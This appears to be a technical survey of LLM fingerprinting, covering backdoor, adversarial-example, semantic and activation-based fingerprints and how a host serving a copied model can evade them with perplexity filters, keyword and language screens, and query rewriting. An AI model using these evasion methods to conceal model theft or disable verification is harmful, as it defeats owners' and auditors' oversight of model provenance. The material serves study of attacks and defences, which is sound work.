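# Evading LLM fingerprints by manipulating queries and answers: attacks and defences

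## How a model is identified by questioning it, and what the host controls

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers set in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and sell access to it through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. Outsiders then see only its answers. LLM fingerprinting means determining, often from the answers alone, whether a model is a copy of a known one or was derived from it by further training, compression or merging.

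A fingerprint is a behaviour or internal pattern that marks a model and its derivatives. The verifier, either the model's owner or an auditor, looks for the fingerprint, and the host runs the suspect model. The term "attacker" refers to the host in some papers and the verifier in others, so this report uses the neutral names. The host may have stolen the model, or it may be a paying licensee that prefers not to disclose whose model it uses.

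### Why an owner would test a served model

In late May 2024, a team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that handles images as well as text. Users soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese company ModelBest. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), the two models had highly similar code, with some variables renamed, and the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), including special symbols that ModelBest had newly defined.

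ModelBest then added evidence from the model's behaviour. Its researchers had spent months scanning and hand-labelling ancient characters from the Warring States period, and had never published the data. Llama3-V could read the characters anyway, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The shared mistakes were stronger evidence than the shared successes, because two good models with separate histories should agree on right answers but have little reason to agree on wrong ones. Nobody had planned the characters as a test, so it was luck that they worked as a fingerprint. The students apologised and conceded that "our architecture is very similar" (South China Morning Post, *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*).

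*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses MiniCPM as its example of one common worry, a broken open-source licence, and Miqu as its example of another, a leaked private model. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, then confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The file was a quantised copy, with weights stored at lower numerical precision, and it carried a watermark. Because the leaker published the weights, anyone could inspect them. A more careful leaker would have kept the file private and sold the model's answers, leaving Mistral only those answers to examine.

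A dispute arose in March 2026 after Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer intercepted Cursor's API traffic and found a model identifier containing Kimi's name. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model themselves. Moonshot called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, so the dispute was over disclosure, not theft. Cursor quickly patched the leak in its traffic, and after that an outsider would have had to identify the model from its behaviour.

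Asking a model for its name is unreliable because the host can instruct it how to answer. *Ox Alpha is GLM*, a post by the marketing agency DEJAN, describes a hidden instruction for a model on the OpenRouter marketplace to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed developer.

Customers also have reason to test models, because API relays, which resell access to other companies' models, can start a conversation on the model the customer pays for and switch to a cheaper one for later turns without telling the customer. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that the second model picks up the style of the conversation so far. When DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet, the preceding text alone lowered a text classifier's detection score from 0.97 to 0.72, with no change to either model.

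*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts fingerprinting methods by the access they need. White-box methods need the suspect model's weights or internal activity. Black-box methods need only queries and answers, so they are the kind that applies when somebody runs a stolen model as a closed service.

### Four kinds of fingerprint

An adversarial-example fingerprint does not change the model. The verifier searches for a query that makes only this model and its derivatives give a chosen answer, usually by greedy coordinate gradient optimisation, an automated search over tokens. ProFLingo, for example, puts an optimised string before a common-sense question so that the model answers incorrectly, such as by saying that the sun rises in the north. The test depends on unrelated models still answering correctly when given the same string. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*,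 Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tried to defeat ten schemes, including ProFLingo and the next two examples.

For a backdoor fingerprint, the owner trains or edits a secret query and answer into the model before releasing it. The query can look ordinary. With a scheme called Chain&Hash, one model learned to begin its answer to an odd question about bougainvillea thorns with the word "Every", and there is no reason to expect that first word from any other model.

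Semantic fingerprints depend on the meaning, domain or style of text rather than on an exact string. In one version, the owner trains the model to favour certain words when it answers questions in a chosen domain, such as health. For each token, a secret random subset of the vocabulary is labelled "green", and the model learns to pick the next token from that subset more often than chance would predict. Readers do not notice the bias, but a verifier who knows the subsets can detect it by asking health questions, counting the green tokens and computing how likely that count would be in unmarked text. The boundary between semantic fingerprints and backdoors is not sharp. EditMF, another of the ten, plants made-up facts about the protagonist of a nonexistent novel, but the verifier can ask about them in any wording.

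The fourth kind, the activation-based fingerprint, is computed from activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes chosen inputs. REEF, for example, feeds the same inputs to two models and checks whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* that these methods typically need white-box access or at least some internal information, though a few approximate it through queries alone. An ordinary API does not return activations, so the verifier needs the weights or a host that agrees to report the activations.

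Unlike these four, another family of methods doesn't require anyone to run the model. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) take one weight matrix from each layer, compute how evenly its strength spreads over different directions, and compare the resulting profile between two models. In their tests, related models scored far above unrelated ones. The method uses no queries or answers, so a host cannot disturb the comparison by tampering with them. But a host can refuse to hand over the weights, as hosts that offer only an API do.

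Comparing weights does not settle every dispute about a model's origin either. On 1 January 2026, the head of a South Korean start-up accused a rival, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported that the accusation rested on a 96.8% similarity in certain LayerNorm parameters, a small set of scaling numbers. Upstage opened its training records the next day, and the dispute ended in a public apology. The accuser's own analysis, *Solar vs GLM*, acknowledges that LayerNorm values alone are not enough to determine whether one model was derived from another.

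Authors also disagree about the word "fingerprint". Shao and colleagues, who built the benchmark LeaFBench, use it only for traits that a verifier finds in an unmodified model, and call any trait added by training a "watermark". Xu and colleagues call both kinds fingerprints, the first intrinsic and the second invasive. Liu and colleagues prefer the narrow usage, and point out that the same mechanism is called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. The broad usage is more practical for a study of hosts, since the same filter can block a query whether the model was trained to give the identifying answer or already gave it. Below, "fingerprint" therefore covers both kinds, and "watermark" means only a statistical pattern in generated text.

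### The path of a query

Between the verifier's question and the verifier's conclusion lies a chain of steps:

query → input filter or rewriter → prompt template → model → decoding → output filter → answer → verifier's decision

Hosts routinely screen queries for abuse, wrap them in instructions and check answers before sending them out. The prompt template is the text that the host places around the query, including the system prompt, a standing instruction that users do not normally see. Decoding turns the model's output into words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

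The verifier holds the two ends of the chain and the host holds everything in between.

| Link | What happens there when the host is hostile |
|---|---|
| Input filter | The host refuses queries that look unnatural |
| Input rewriter | The host rewords the query, so that the exact trigger never reaches the model |
| Prompt template | The host adds system instructions, directions to reason first, or retrieved documents |
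| Model | The weights stay as they are; activation-based fingerprints arise here |
| Decoding | The host suppresses words that look like a fingerprint answer, or words that it has learned to associate with fingerprints |
| Output filter | The host checks the finished answer against other models, or has one of them rewrite or replace it |
| Verifier's decision | The verifier chooses the queries, the matching rule and the number of matches that count as proof |

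The trigger in the second row is the query, or the feature of a query, that should activate the fingerprint. A few mechanisms can apply at two links. For example, a host that has worked out which words a watermark favours can make them less likely during decoding or remove them from the finished text. Activation-based fingerprints also depend on the earlier links, because rewriting the query or adding text around it changes what the model processes.

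### What the host knows and holds

A threat model lists what each side knows and can do. Nasery and colleagues make four assumptions about the host, each of which rules out or allows a particular move.

The fingerprinting method is public, so the host can make practice fingerprints on the same model and tune a filter on them. But the randomness used to make the real fingerprints is secret, so the host cannot just block a list of known queries and has to recognise them by some general property. The host also holds the weights, so it can read the full set of probabilities at every step of an answer, which no API customer could, and run as many offline experiments as it likes.

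The fourth assumption is that the host has no other model of equal quality. A host with a second model just as good could use it to rephrase every answer or to answer every query instead, which would remove a fingerprint in the first model's wording. Nasery and colleagues reply that such a host would have had no reason to steal the first model. This argument is persuasive when the stolen model is clearly the best available, but less so when several models perform about equally well. It also leaves open what a host could do by using weaker models only for suspicious queries.

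Their host may also alter the weights offline, but the host considered from here on serves the copied model unchanged and manipulates only the queries and answers. It aims to evade the verifier's test while keeping ordinary users satisfied, so it can't evade the test by simply refusing every query.

### How researchers measure success

The fingerprint success rate (FSR) is the share of fingerprint queries that get the expected answer. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that fail to verify after the host intervenes. If a model carries 128 working fingerprints and a filter stops 96 of them, the FSR drops to 25% and the ASR is 75%. If only 120 had worked before the filter was applied, the eight that never worked would still count towards the ASR, so the ASR should be reported with the FSR measured before the host intervened.

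Utility is how well the served model still performs for ordinary users. Nasery and colleagues calculate it as average accuracy, relative to the model before the intervention, on four sets of test questions: IFEval (following instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science) and TriviaQA (short facts). They apply the intervention to a model without fingerprints, so that any damage from planting the fingerprint does not count against the host. A utility of 95% means the model has lost 5% of its original accuracy. The average can hide uneven losses. In their tests, TriviaQA suffered most from longer interference with decoding, because a short factual answer leaves no room to recover. The measure also leaves out delay and computing cost, which matter to a business.

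Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, its logarithm is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to token $x_i$ after reading the tokens before it. Perplexity itself is the exponential of this average. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10 and its logarithm about 2.3. A string of unrelated fragments, with a probability of one in ten thousand for each token, has a perplexity of 10,000 and a logarithm of about 9.2. The scoring model need not be the one that answers. A small, cheap one will often do.

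To turn such a score into a filter, the host must choose a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fingerprint queries but also rejects more ordinary ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of fingerprint queries caught against the share of ordinary queries wrongly flagged, over all possible thresholds. The area under that curve (AUC or AUROC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen fingerprint query scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Even with a high AUC, a filter can reject many ordinary queries, because nearly all traffic is ordinary. A host that receives a million queries a day and wrongly flags 1% of them rejects about 10,000.

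All of these fingerprint figures depend on a rule for when an answer counts as a match. Nasery and colleagues compare three such rules. Prefix matching requires the answer to begin with the expected response, substring matching allows the expected response to appear anywhere in the answer, and keyword matching requires only one chosen word from the expected response. For their toy question, the capital of France, the expected response could be "Paris is the capital" and the keyword "Paris".

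| Answer that the host returns | Prefix | Substring | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | match | match | match |
| I believe Paris is the capital. | no | match | match |
| The capital of France is Paris. | no | no | match |
| I am not sure. | no | no | no |

The choice of matching rule can greatly change the result. When Nasery and colleagues applied their simplest decoding attack to one backdoor scheme, the ASR was 80% under prefix matching and 38% under keyword matching. The attack steered the model away from the expected opening, but the model then produced the secret word a little later. Looser rules can also produce false matches. Any competent model will mention Paris in answer to the toy question, so a verifier who matches on keywords needs words that an unrelated model would almost never produce in that place.

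The ASR is also measured per query, while a claim of ownership rests on the whole set. With 128 fingerprints, an ASR of 90% still leaves about 13 matches. If an unrelated model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each expected answer, independently of the others, three or more matches would occur by accident about once in 3,000 tests, and 13 practically never. To evade a verifier that counts matches across the whole set, a host would need an ASR much closer to 100%.

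## Blocking queries that look unnatural

A host can evade a test by refusing to answer the verifier's queries, if it can distinguish them from other users' queries. It can do this without knowing which fingerprint a query belongs to or what answer the verifier expects, as long as fingerprint queries have a property that ordinary queries lack. Adversarial-example fingerprints have such a property, because an automated search generates their queries, which don't need to be readable.

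### How the search writes a query

The verifier starts with a question *p*, a string *s* to attach to it, and a target answer *y* of *L* tokens. The search looks for the string that makes the target answer most probable:

$$s^*=\arg\max_s \sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(y_i\mid p,s,y_{<i})$$

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10²⁸⁸ strings of 64 tokens, too many to try. Greedy coordinate gradient search, which comes from research on jailbreaks (queries that get a model to break its safety rules), changes one token at a time. It computes the gradient, which is how the target's probability would respond to small changes at each position, and uses it to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on several hundred of them, keeps the best and repeats the process. *SRAF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) allows up to 1,000 rounds.

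The formula doesn't reward readable text, so a piece of a Russian word followed by a Chinese character stays in the query if it raises the probability of the target. Nasery and colleagues print an example RoFL query that mixes Cyrillic, Latin and Chinese characters, sometimes within what looks like a single word.

Four published schemes use this search for different targets. TRAP, the first scheme to use adversarial examples as fingerprints for language models, optimises a string so that the model answers with a number the verifier chose in secret. ProFLingo's strings produce wrong answers to common-sense questions. RoFL starts from random tokens instead of a question, takes the model's output as the target, and adjusts the tokens until the original model and several models derived from it all give that output. MergePrint searches for a query that should still work after someone merges the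 model with another, then trains the query and its answer into the weights, so it is a backdoor fingerprint whose trigger is an adversarial example.

### Scoring each query with a small model

To set up the filter that Nasery and colleagues built, the host uses a small language model, such as GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, to compute the log-perplexity of real user queries. Nasery and colleagues took these queries from WildChat, a collection of logged conversations with chatbots. The host then sets a threshold that nearly all of the queries fall below. It scores every incoming query before the main model runs and refuses any query above the threshold.

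Running a model of this size takes little compute compared with serving a large one. The verifier also can't prove anything from the refusals, because an honest host might refuse the same queries. Perplexity filters were already a known defence against jailbreaks, which use the same kind of string.

Perplexity is also the best possible score for one version of the problem, and the reason is short. Suppose that a query of *n* tokens comes either from the scoring model itself or from a source that draws every token at random from a vocabulary of *V* tokens. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

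$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})+n\log V=n(\log V-\ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the log-perplexity. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same rate of false alarms catches more of the random strings than a threshold on this ratio. For queries of a given length, that is a threshold on $\ell$. The guarantee covers random tokens only. RoFL queries start out as random tokens, which makes them especially easy to filter, but a verifier who writes queries in some other way falls outside the guarantee.

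Nasery and colleagues tested the filter on 128 fingerprints each from ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint. With Llama-3.2-1B as the scorer, the ASR reached 100% against all three, with little or no loss of utility. ProFLingo's optimised string raised the score enough for the filter to block the query, even though the string has only 32 tokens and an ordinary question follows it.

GPT-2, an older and weaker model, did nearly as well in most of these tests. It did worse on the RoFL fingerprints made for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the ASR was about 90%. Roughly 13 of the 128 queries got through, which is enough for a verifier who counts matches across the whole set. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but one plausible cause is that GPT-2 learned mostly from English text, so it also gives high scores to ordinary queries in other languages and the threshold has to be higher.

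The reported utility is probably higher than real users would see, because it was measured on four sets of tidy English test questions, which a perplexity filter is unlikely to block. Real users also paste in error logs, source code, product numbers and half-finished sentences. The test on WildChat is more informative, and its result also favoured the host, because the scores of WildChat queries and RoFL fingerprints hardly overlapped when Llama-3.2-1B computed them.

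### A worked example, and a warning about scores

*CoTSRF* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that show how a host might choose a threshold. Its fingerprint, also called CoTSRF, uses ordinary reasoning questions as queries. The paper scored 100 queries with GPT-2 to compare CoTSRF's queries with TRAP's and with plain reasoning questions that carried no fingerprint. The figures are perplexities, not their logarithms.

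| Queries | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning questions | 10.2 | 75.7 | 1,204.5 |
| TRAP | 1,989.5 | 16,467.4 | 71,995.5 |
| CoTSRF | 10.6 | 28.4 | 61.3 |

If the host sets its threshold at 1,204.5, the highest score among the plain questions, it refuses every TRAP query without refusing any plain question. Even the most natural-looking TRAP query scores 1,989.5. All the CoTSRF queries get through.

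The averages exaggerate the gap between plain questions and TRAP queries. In logarithms, the strangest plain question scores 7.1 and the least strange TRAP query 7.6. The 7.1 comes from a single question in a sample that contained only reasoning questions. If 1% of real users' queries scored above 1,989.5, the host would have to refuse some of them or let some TRAP queries through.

A perplexity threshold is valid only for the model that produced the scores. *From Construction to Injection* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) scored the Alpaca dataset of everyday instructions with three models. The average perplexity was 68 with Llama-3.2-3B, 57 with Mistral-7B and 102 with Qwen-3-8B. A query that scores 100 is therefore about average for Qwen but well above average for Mistral.

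This causes trouble when readers or authors compare figures across papers. *Construction-Driven Injection* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average perplexity of 96 for its own triggers, 153 for plain English triggers and 1,302 for garbled ones. The last two figures are the averages, rounded to whole numbers, of the scores that Li and colleagues had obtained from their three models. Cui and colleagues used different models, so their 96 may not be on the same scale as the other two. The garbled triggers stand out on any scale, but the gap between 96 and 153 could be partly an effect of the scoring.

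Most backdoor fingerprints easily pass a perplexity filter. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten schemes and list only four as having unnatural queries: ProFLingo, RoFL, MergePrint and Instructional Fingerprinting, an early backdoor scheme that asks the model to decrypt a garbled message. The other six use short phrases or questions in normal language.

### Keywords, judges and language identifiers

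A host can block some fingerprint queries without measuring perplexity. Every Instructional Fingerprinting query follows one template, which includes the word "fingerprint" in capital letters, so filtering for that word would block them all and almost no queries from other users. A keyword filter fails against Chain&Hash because its questions share no wording that a host could list in advance.

Nasery and colleagues point out that a host that discovered the domain of a semantic fingerprint, such as health, could also block queries about it. But a general chatbot that refused all health questions would lose many users, so this threat is more serious when the domain is narrow.

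A more flexible way to screen queries is to ask a language model whether a real user is likely to have written each one. Unlike a perplexity score, this LLM judge's verdict can take account of a query's meaning, so it could flag a grammatical question with no sensible purpose or a table of meaningless fragments. However, it requires an extra model call for every query and may reject genuine but eccentric requests. Nasery and colleagues, Ren and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues did not test an LLM judge, so their results don't show how many fingerprints one would catch or how many customers it would inconvenience.

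Language identifiers, such as the widely used fastText and CLD3, are small programs that estimate what language a text is in. They need less compute than perplexity filters, and a host can use one to flag queries that mix languages in an unusual way. Some mixed-language triggers have low perplexity, so a perplexity filter can miss them.

Fingerprint designers have responded to these screens with queries that look more natural. These defences are hard to judge because their success depends on how much the host knows. Li and colleagues assume the host knows that the model carries a fingerprint but not what kind, so it uses general-purpose filters. Cui and colleagues assume much the same. Nasery and colleagues assume the host knows the method, which is more realistic for any scheme described in a published paper.

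### Hiding the string in a table

SRAF, called RAP-SM in an earlier version of the paper, keeps the optimised string but disguises it. The verifier cuts the string into eight pieces and places them in the cells of a Markdown table. The search adjusts the 64 tokens inside the cells but leaves the column headings and the vertical bars between cells fixed. Wang and colleagues reason that models are trained on many tables with odd contents, so a strange token is less surprising in a cell than at the end of a sentence.

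The disguise lowers perplexity considerably. In their comparison, TRAP and ProFLingo queries had log-perplexities of about 7 to 10, while SRAF queries largely overlapped with ordinary prompts. In another of their experiments, perplexity ranged from 438 to 735 across six table designs (6.1 to 6.6 in logarithms), which suggests that the overlap is limited. If GPT-2 produced these scores too, a threshold of 1,204.5 would let all six designs through, but their perplexity would still be several times that of the average reasoning question in the table above.

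Averaging may explain part of the improvement. Log-perplexity is a mean over all the tokens in a query, so predictable text around a strange string lowers the mean. For example, if 64 optimised tokens average 9 and the 64 surrounding tokens of bars, headings and ordinary question average 3, the whole query averages 6, a perplexity of about 400. The optimised tokens alone would have a perplexity of about 8,100. The six designs fit this explanation, since replacing meaningful headings with random ones raised the perplexity from 438 to 562 while the fingerprints worked about equally well.

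A host that knew of SRAF could undo the averaging by scoring a query in short stretches and judging it by the worst one, or by removing the bars and headings and scoring only the cells' contents. If tokens really are less surprising inside a table, as Wang and colleagues believe, the first method might miss some queries, but the second would avoid this problem by removing the table. An LLM judge would probably also object to a table of meaningless fragments. These filters would mainly harm users who paste in tables of part numbers or codes. SRAF looks very vulnerable to a host that knows how it works, but this is a prediction, because Wang and colleagues tested no filter aimed at tables.

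SRAF has a second component, meant to keep the fingerprint working in modified copies of the model. Instead of optimising the string for one model, the search maximises the average over *N* related models and *K* chat templates, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends:

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log P(y\mid p,s;M_i,t_j)$$

The best combination paired Llama-2-7B with a pruned version of itself (made smaller by removing parts) and used two templates. It raised the FSR on Llama-2-7B from 78% to 98%. It also raised the average rate of false matches on unrelated models from 0.3% to 3.5%, and the rate on Qwen2.5-7B reached 8%.

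Because of those false matches, even a filter that misses some queries helps the host. If a verifier sends 100 such queries, an unrelated Qwen model would match about eight of them. A stolen Llama-2 behind a filter that stops 90% of the queries would match about ten, so the verifier could hardly tell the two cases apart.

### Triggers made of real words

Designers of backdoor fingerprints can choose any trigger, so they do not need an optimised string, but a trigger made of plain words may turn up in normal use. Li and colleagues tested this with triggers that are short English phrases in capitals. When they added the phrases to the ends of ordinary sentences, the models gave the fingerprint answer in roughly 60 to 70% of cases, compared with about 5% when the phrases were in lower case. Garbled triggers avoid this problem, but a perplexity filter catches them.

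Li and colleagues' compromise is a code-mixed trigger, which combines words from several languages. They translate some of the words in an English phrase into other languages, discard the versions that aren't mixed enough, and keep the remaining one with the lowest perplexity. A typical result is a two-word phrase with one word in Russian and the other in Chinese. Users are unlikely to type such a phrase, but its words are real and fit together in meaning. Li and colleagues suggest that multilingual models represent words with the same meaning in similar ways, so translating a word doesn't raise perplexity much.

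The perplexity figures support the design. A common rule treats a query as normal if its perplexity is no more than one standard deviation above the average for everyday instructions. The average code-mixed trigger was within this limit with all three scoring models, although only narrowly with Llama. The average English trigger exceeded the limit with two of the three, perhaps because it was a bare phrase in capitals. Garbled triggers far exceeded it with all three.

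Models with code-mixed fingerprints never gave the fingerprint answer by accident in tests, but the test sentences contained the English versions of the trigger phrases, not the mixed-language ones. The tests therefore show only that the English versions don't trigger the fingerprint. It is reasonable to assume that nobody will type the mixed-language versions by accident, but the tests didn't establish this.

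A language identifier is the obvious way to detect queries that mix languages. Cui and colleagues tested two, fastText and CLD3, on 132 code-mixed triggers they had built, 11 for each of 12 languages that include Bengali, Polish and Vietnamese. They presented the triggers both alone and inside natural questions written mostly in one language. On average, the identifiers flagged 37.4% of the triggers presented alone, 4.1% of those inside a question, and 3.1% of natural questions with no trigger.

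A host that refused every flagged query would stop only about five of the 132 wrapped triggers, while turning away 31,000 of every million ordinary questions in those languages. Even with bare triggers, more than 80 would get through. Cui and colleagues describe the estimate as preliminary.

The wrapping works because both programs classified the query as a whole, and most of the query was in one language. A host that knew about code-mixing could check the words one by one and look for a short run in which the language changes twice. Cui and colleagues didn't run this test, which would probably find many more of the triggers. How many genuine queries it would also block depends on the customers. Many bilingual people routinely mix languages, and Li and colleagues note that code-mixed triggers resemble some of what real users write. A host that serves mostly English-speaking programmers might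 accept blocking those queries, whereas one with many customers in India probably couldn't.

### Spreading the trigger over a conversation

All the filters so far examine one message at a time. *CTCC* (2025) describes a backdoor fingerprint whose trigger is a relation between two messages. In the paper's example, a user says they dislike drinking water and later mentions drinking three bottles of it that day. Each message looks natural on its own, but the model has learned to give the fingerprint answer when the second contradicts the first.

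Training requires three kinds of conversation. In the first, the later message contradicts the earlier one, and the model learns to give the fingerprint answer. The second opens with the same message but continues consistently, and the model learns to reply normally, so that the opening message alone doesn't become a trigger. The third consists of everyday conversations, which preserve the model's general behaviour. With about 2,000 training examples, the FSR was 100% on both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B before anyone modified the models.

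The design also limits the damage if a trigger leaks. A host that learns a secret question can block it, but blocking one contradiction does little because the verifier can write new ones under the same rule. The reported FSR includes contradictions that were absent from training.

The rule is public, however, and a host could screen for it. Programs that detect contradictions between sentences have existed for years, and an LLM with access to the conversation could do the same job. *CTCC* measures how natural its queries are by their perplexity, which mostly reflects fluency. Two fluent sentences can both have low perplexity even if they contradict each other, so low perplexity would be little evidence that the scheme can evade a contradiction detector.

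Such a detector could flag ordinary users, because people correct themselves, change their minds and ask about hypothetical cases, all of which can look like contradictions. The host would also have to compare each new message with everything the user had said before. Alternatively, the host could delete earlier messages so that the model never receives both halves of the trigger, but this would also break ordinary conversations.

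### Asking ordinary questions

CoTSRF avoids this problem because it uses no trigger. The verifier asks 50 or 100 reasoning questions, adds a standard request to plan the solution and work through it step by step, and examines how the model reasons. The premise is that each model has a characteristic way of setting out an argument that persists when the wording changes.

To measure this, Ren and colleagues train a second, smaller model that turns each answer into a list of numbers. They train it to place two answers by the same model to the same question close together, and answers by other models further away. The verifier then computes the distances between pairs of answers from the known model, and the distances between the known model's answers and the suspect's. If the suspect is a copy, the two sets of distances should have nearly the same distribution. The verifier compares them by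 their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ, and treats a value below a threshold as a match.

With 100 questions, the method recognised every copy of the three 7-billion-parameter models that Ren and colleagues tested, and never mistook one of the three for another. Models not used in training were harder to distinguish. In a test with 50 questions, a model was declared a copy of Guanaco if its divergence from Guanaco was below 8. The other two models had an average divergence of 303.6, but InternLM2.5, which was not used in training, averaged only 19.4 and was wrongly declared a copy in 3% of tests. Doubling the number of questions removed those errors. A secret word identifies a copy with near-certainty, whereas this method relies on a statistical judgement that becomes harder as more models reason alike. Ren and colleagues concede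 that two models trained independently on the same data with the same methods might be indistinguishable.

Perplexity is the only filter tested, and all the queries passed it. An LLM judge would have little reason to flag a sensible reasoning question. A keyword filter could look for the two-sentence request that every query contains, but the wording comes from a published prompting method, so the filter could also block other people who use it. The verifier could also try rephrasing the request, though this might change the reasoning being measured.

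A better-informed host would screen for patterns across queries. Fifty puzzles in a row from one new account, all with the same ending, would be conspicuous even if no single puzzle looked strange. The verifier could avoid detection by spreading the questions over several accounts and weeks and mixing them with other requests. Ren and colleagues test neither the screen nor this way around it. A host using the screen would also risk refusing students with homework and developers who run standard test questions to compare models before buying.

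## Rewriting the query before the model sees it

A host can reword each query, or only those that look slightly odd, before the model sees it, so it doesn't have to decide which queries to refuse. Ordinary users and the verifier still get answers, but the verifier's answer may no longer contain the fingerprint.

### What survives a rewrite

The crudest form of rewriting deletes characters at random. It needs no second model and takes almost no time, but it damages every query. Replacing single words with synonyms, using a dictionary or a small language model, does less damage because the sentence keeps its structure. A host can also have a language model paraphrase the whole query. Back-translation translates the query into another language and back, which usually changes the wording.

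The effect on a fingerprint depends on what counts as the trigger. Let *T* be the set of all inputs that make the model give the fingerprint answer, and let *R*(*q*) be the query *q* after rewriting. The fingerprint survives if

$$R(q)\in T$$

For an adversarial-example fingerprint, *T* contains little besides the optimised string, so the fingerprint survives only if the rewriter leaves that string unchanged. For a semantic fingerprint that responds to health questions, *T* contains nearly every health question, so any rewrite that keeps to the subject stays inside *T*. For backdoors, the size of *T* varies. A model that has learned one wording often responds to similar ones, but the owner can't be sure in advance how similar they must be.

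Suppose the host asks a language model to put every query into plain modern English without changing its meaning. The queries below are invented.

| Fingerprint | Query as sent | Query after the paraphrase | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | "vel]] Müde 7lantern ;of Where does the sun rise?" | "In which direction does the sun rise?" | Lost with the string |
| Backdoor, odd question | "Do bougainvillea thorns keep secrets?" | "Can the thorns of a bougainvillea keep a secret?" | Uncertain |
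| Backdoor, contradiction | "I can't stand coffee", and later "My third coffee today was the best" | "I dislike coffee", and later "The best coffee I had today was the third" | Kept |
| Semantic, by topic | "How much should I drink with a fever?" | "What amount of fluid is sensible during a fever?" | Kept |
| Semantic, by style | "Prithee, how deep a cup doth fever ask?" | "How much should someone drink with a fever?" | Lost with the style |
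| Activation-based | "The ferry leaves at noon." | "The ferry departs at midday." | Altered, because the model processes a different sentence |

A paraphrase should keep a query's meaning but can change its style, so a topic is a more reliable trigger for a fingerprint than a writing style. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) designed the fingerprint that favours "green" tokens within one domain. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, they argue that altered queries "generally remain inside the domain". But their main example of a domain is French, and a language is easier to remove than a topic. A host could translate French queries into English before the model sees them, then translate the answers back. French-speaking customers would wait longer and get slightly worse French, but a host with few such customers might accept that.

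### Deleting characters

In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) deleted 5% or 10% of the characters in each fingerprint query. They repeated each test ten times because the result depends on which characters are deleted. They compared the fingerprint success rate (FSR) of their own scheme, EverTracer, with that of three others on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. ProFLingo's software did not support Llama-3.

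| Scheme | Llama-2, intact | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | Llama-3, intact | 5% deleted | 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo | 100% | 26% | 12% | – | – | – |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 95% | 75% | 100% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Chain&Hash | 90% | 82% | 68% | 100% | 36% | 28% |
| EverTracer | 98% | 49% | 37% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

ProFLingo is vulnerable because its search chose tokens that work together, and a 100-character string loses five characters at the lower setting. Instructional Fingerprinting also uses garbled text, but the model learned that text in training, inside a fixed dialogue template. Xu, Han and Xing think the template helps by spreading the trigger over more text, which makes a random deletion less likely to hit a vital part. The rise from 87.5% to 92.5% on Llama-3 is probably noise. Ten repeats of the scheme's usual eight queries make 80 attempts,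 so the difference is four attempts.

Chain&Hash is harder to explain. Xu, Han and Xing expected the stronger model to cope better with damaged text, but it did much worse. Papers from overlapping teams add two more models. In *CTCC*, Chain&Hash kept an FSR of 55% on Mistral after 10% deletion, and Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *KinGuard*, report 92% on Qwen2.5. So the same scheme ranges from 28% to 92% depending on the model that carries it. (Both papers also repeat the Llama-2 figures for the three older schemes exactly, so those figures look like one experiment, not three.)

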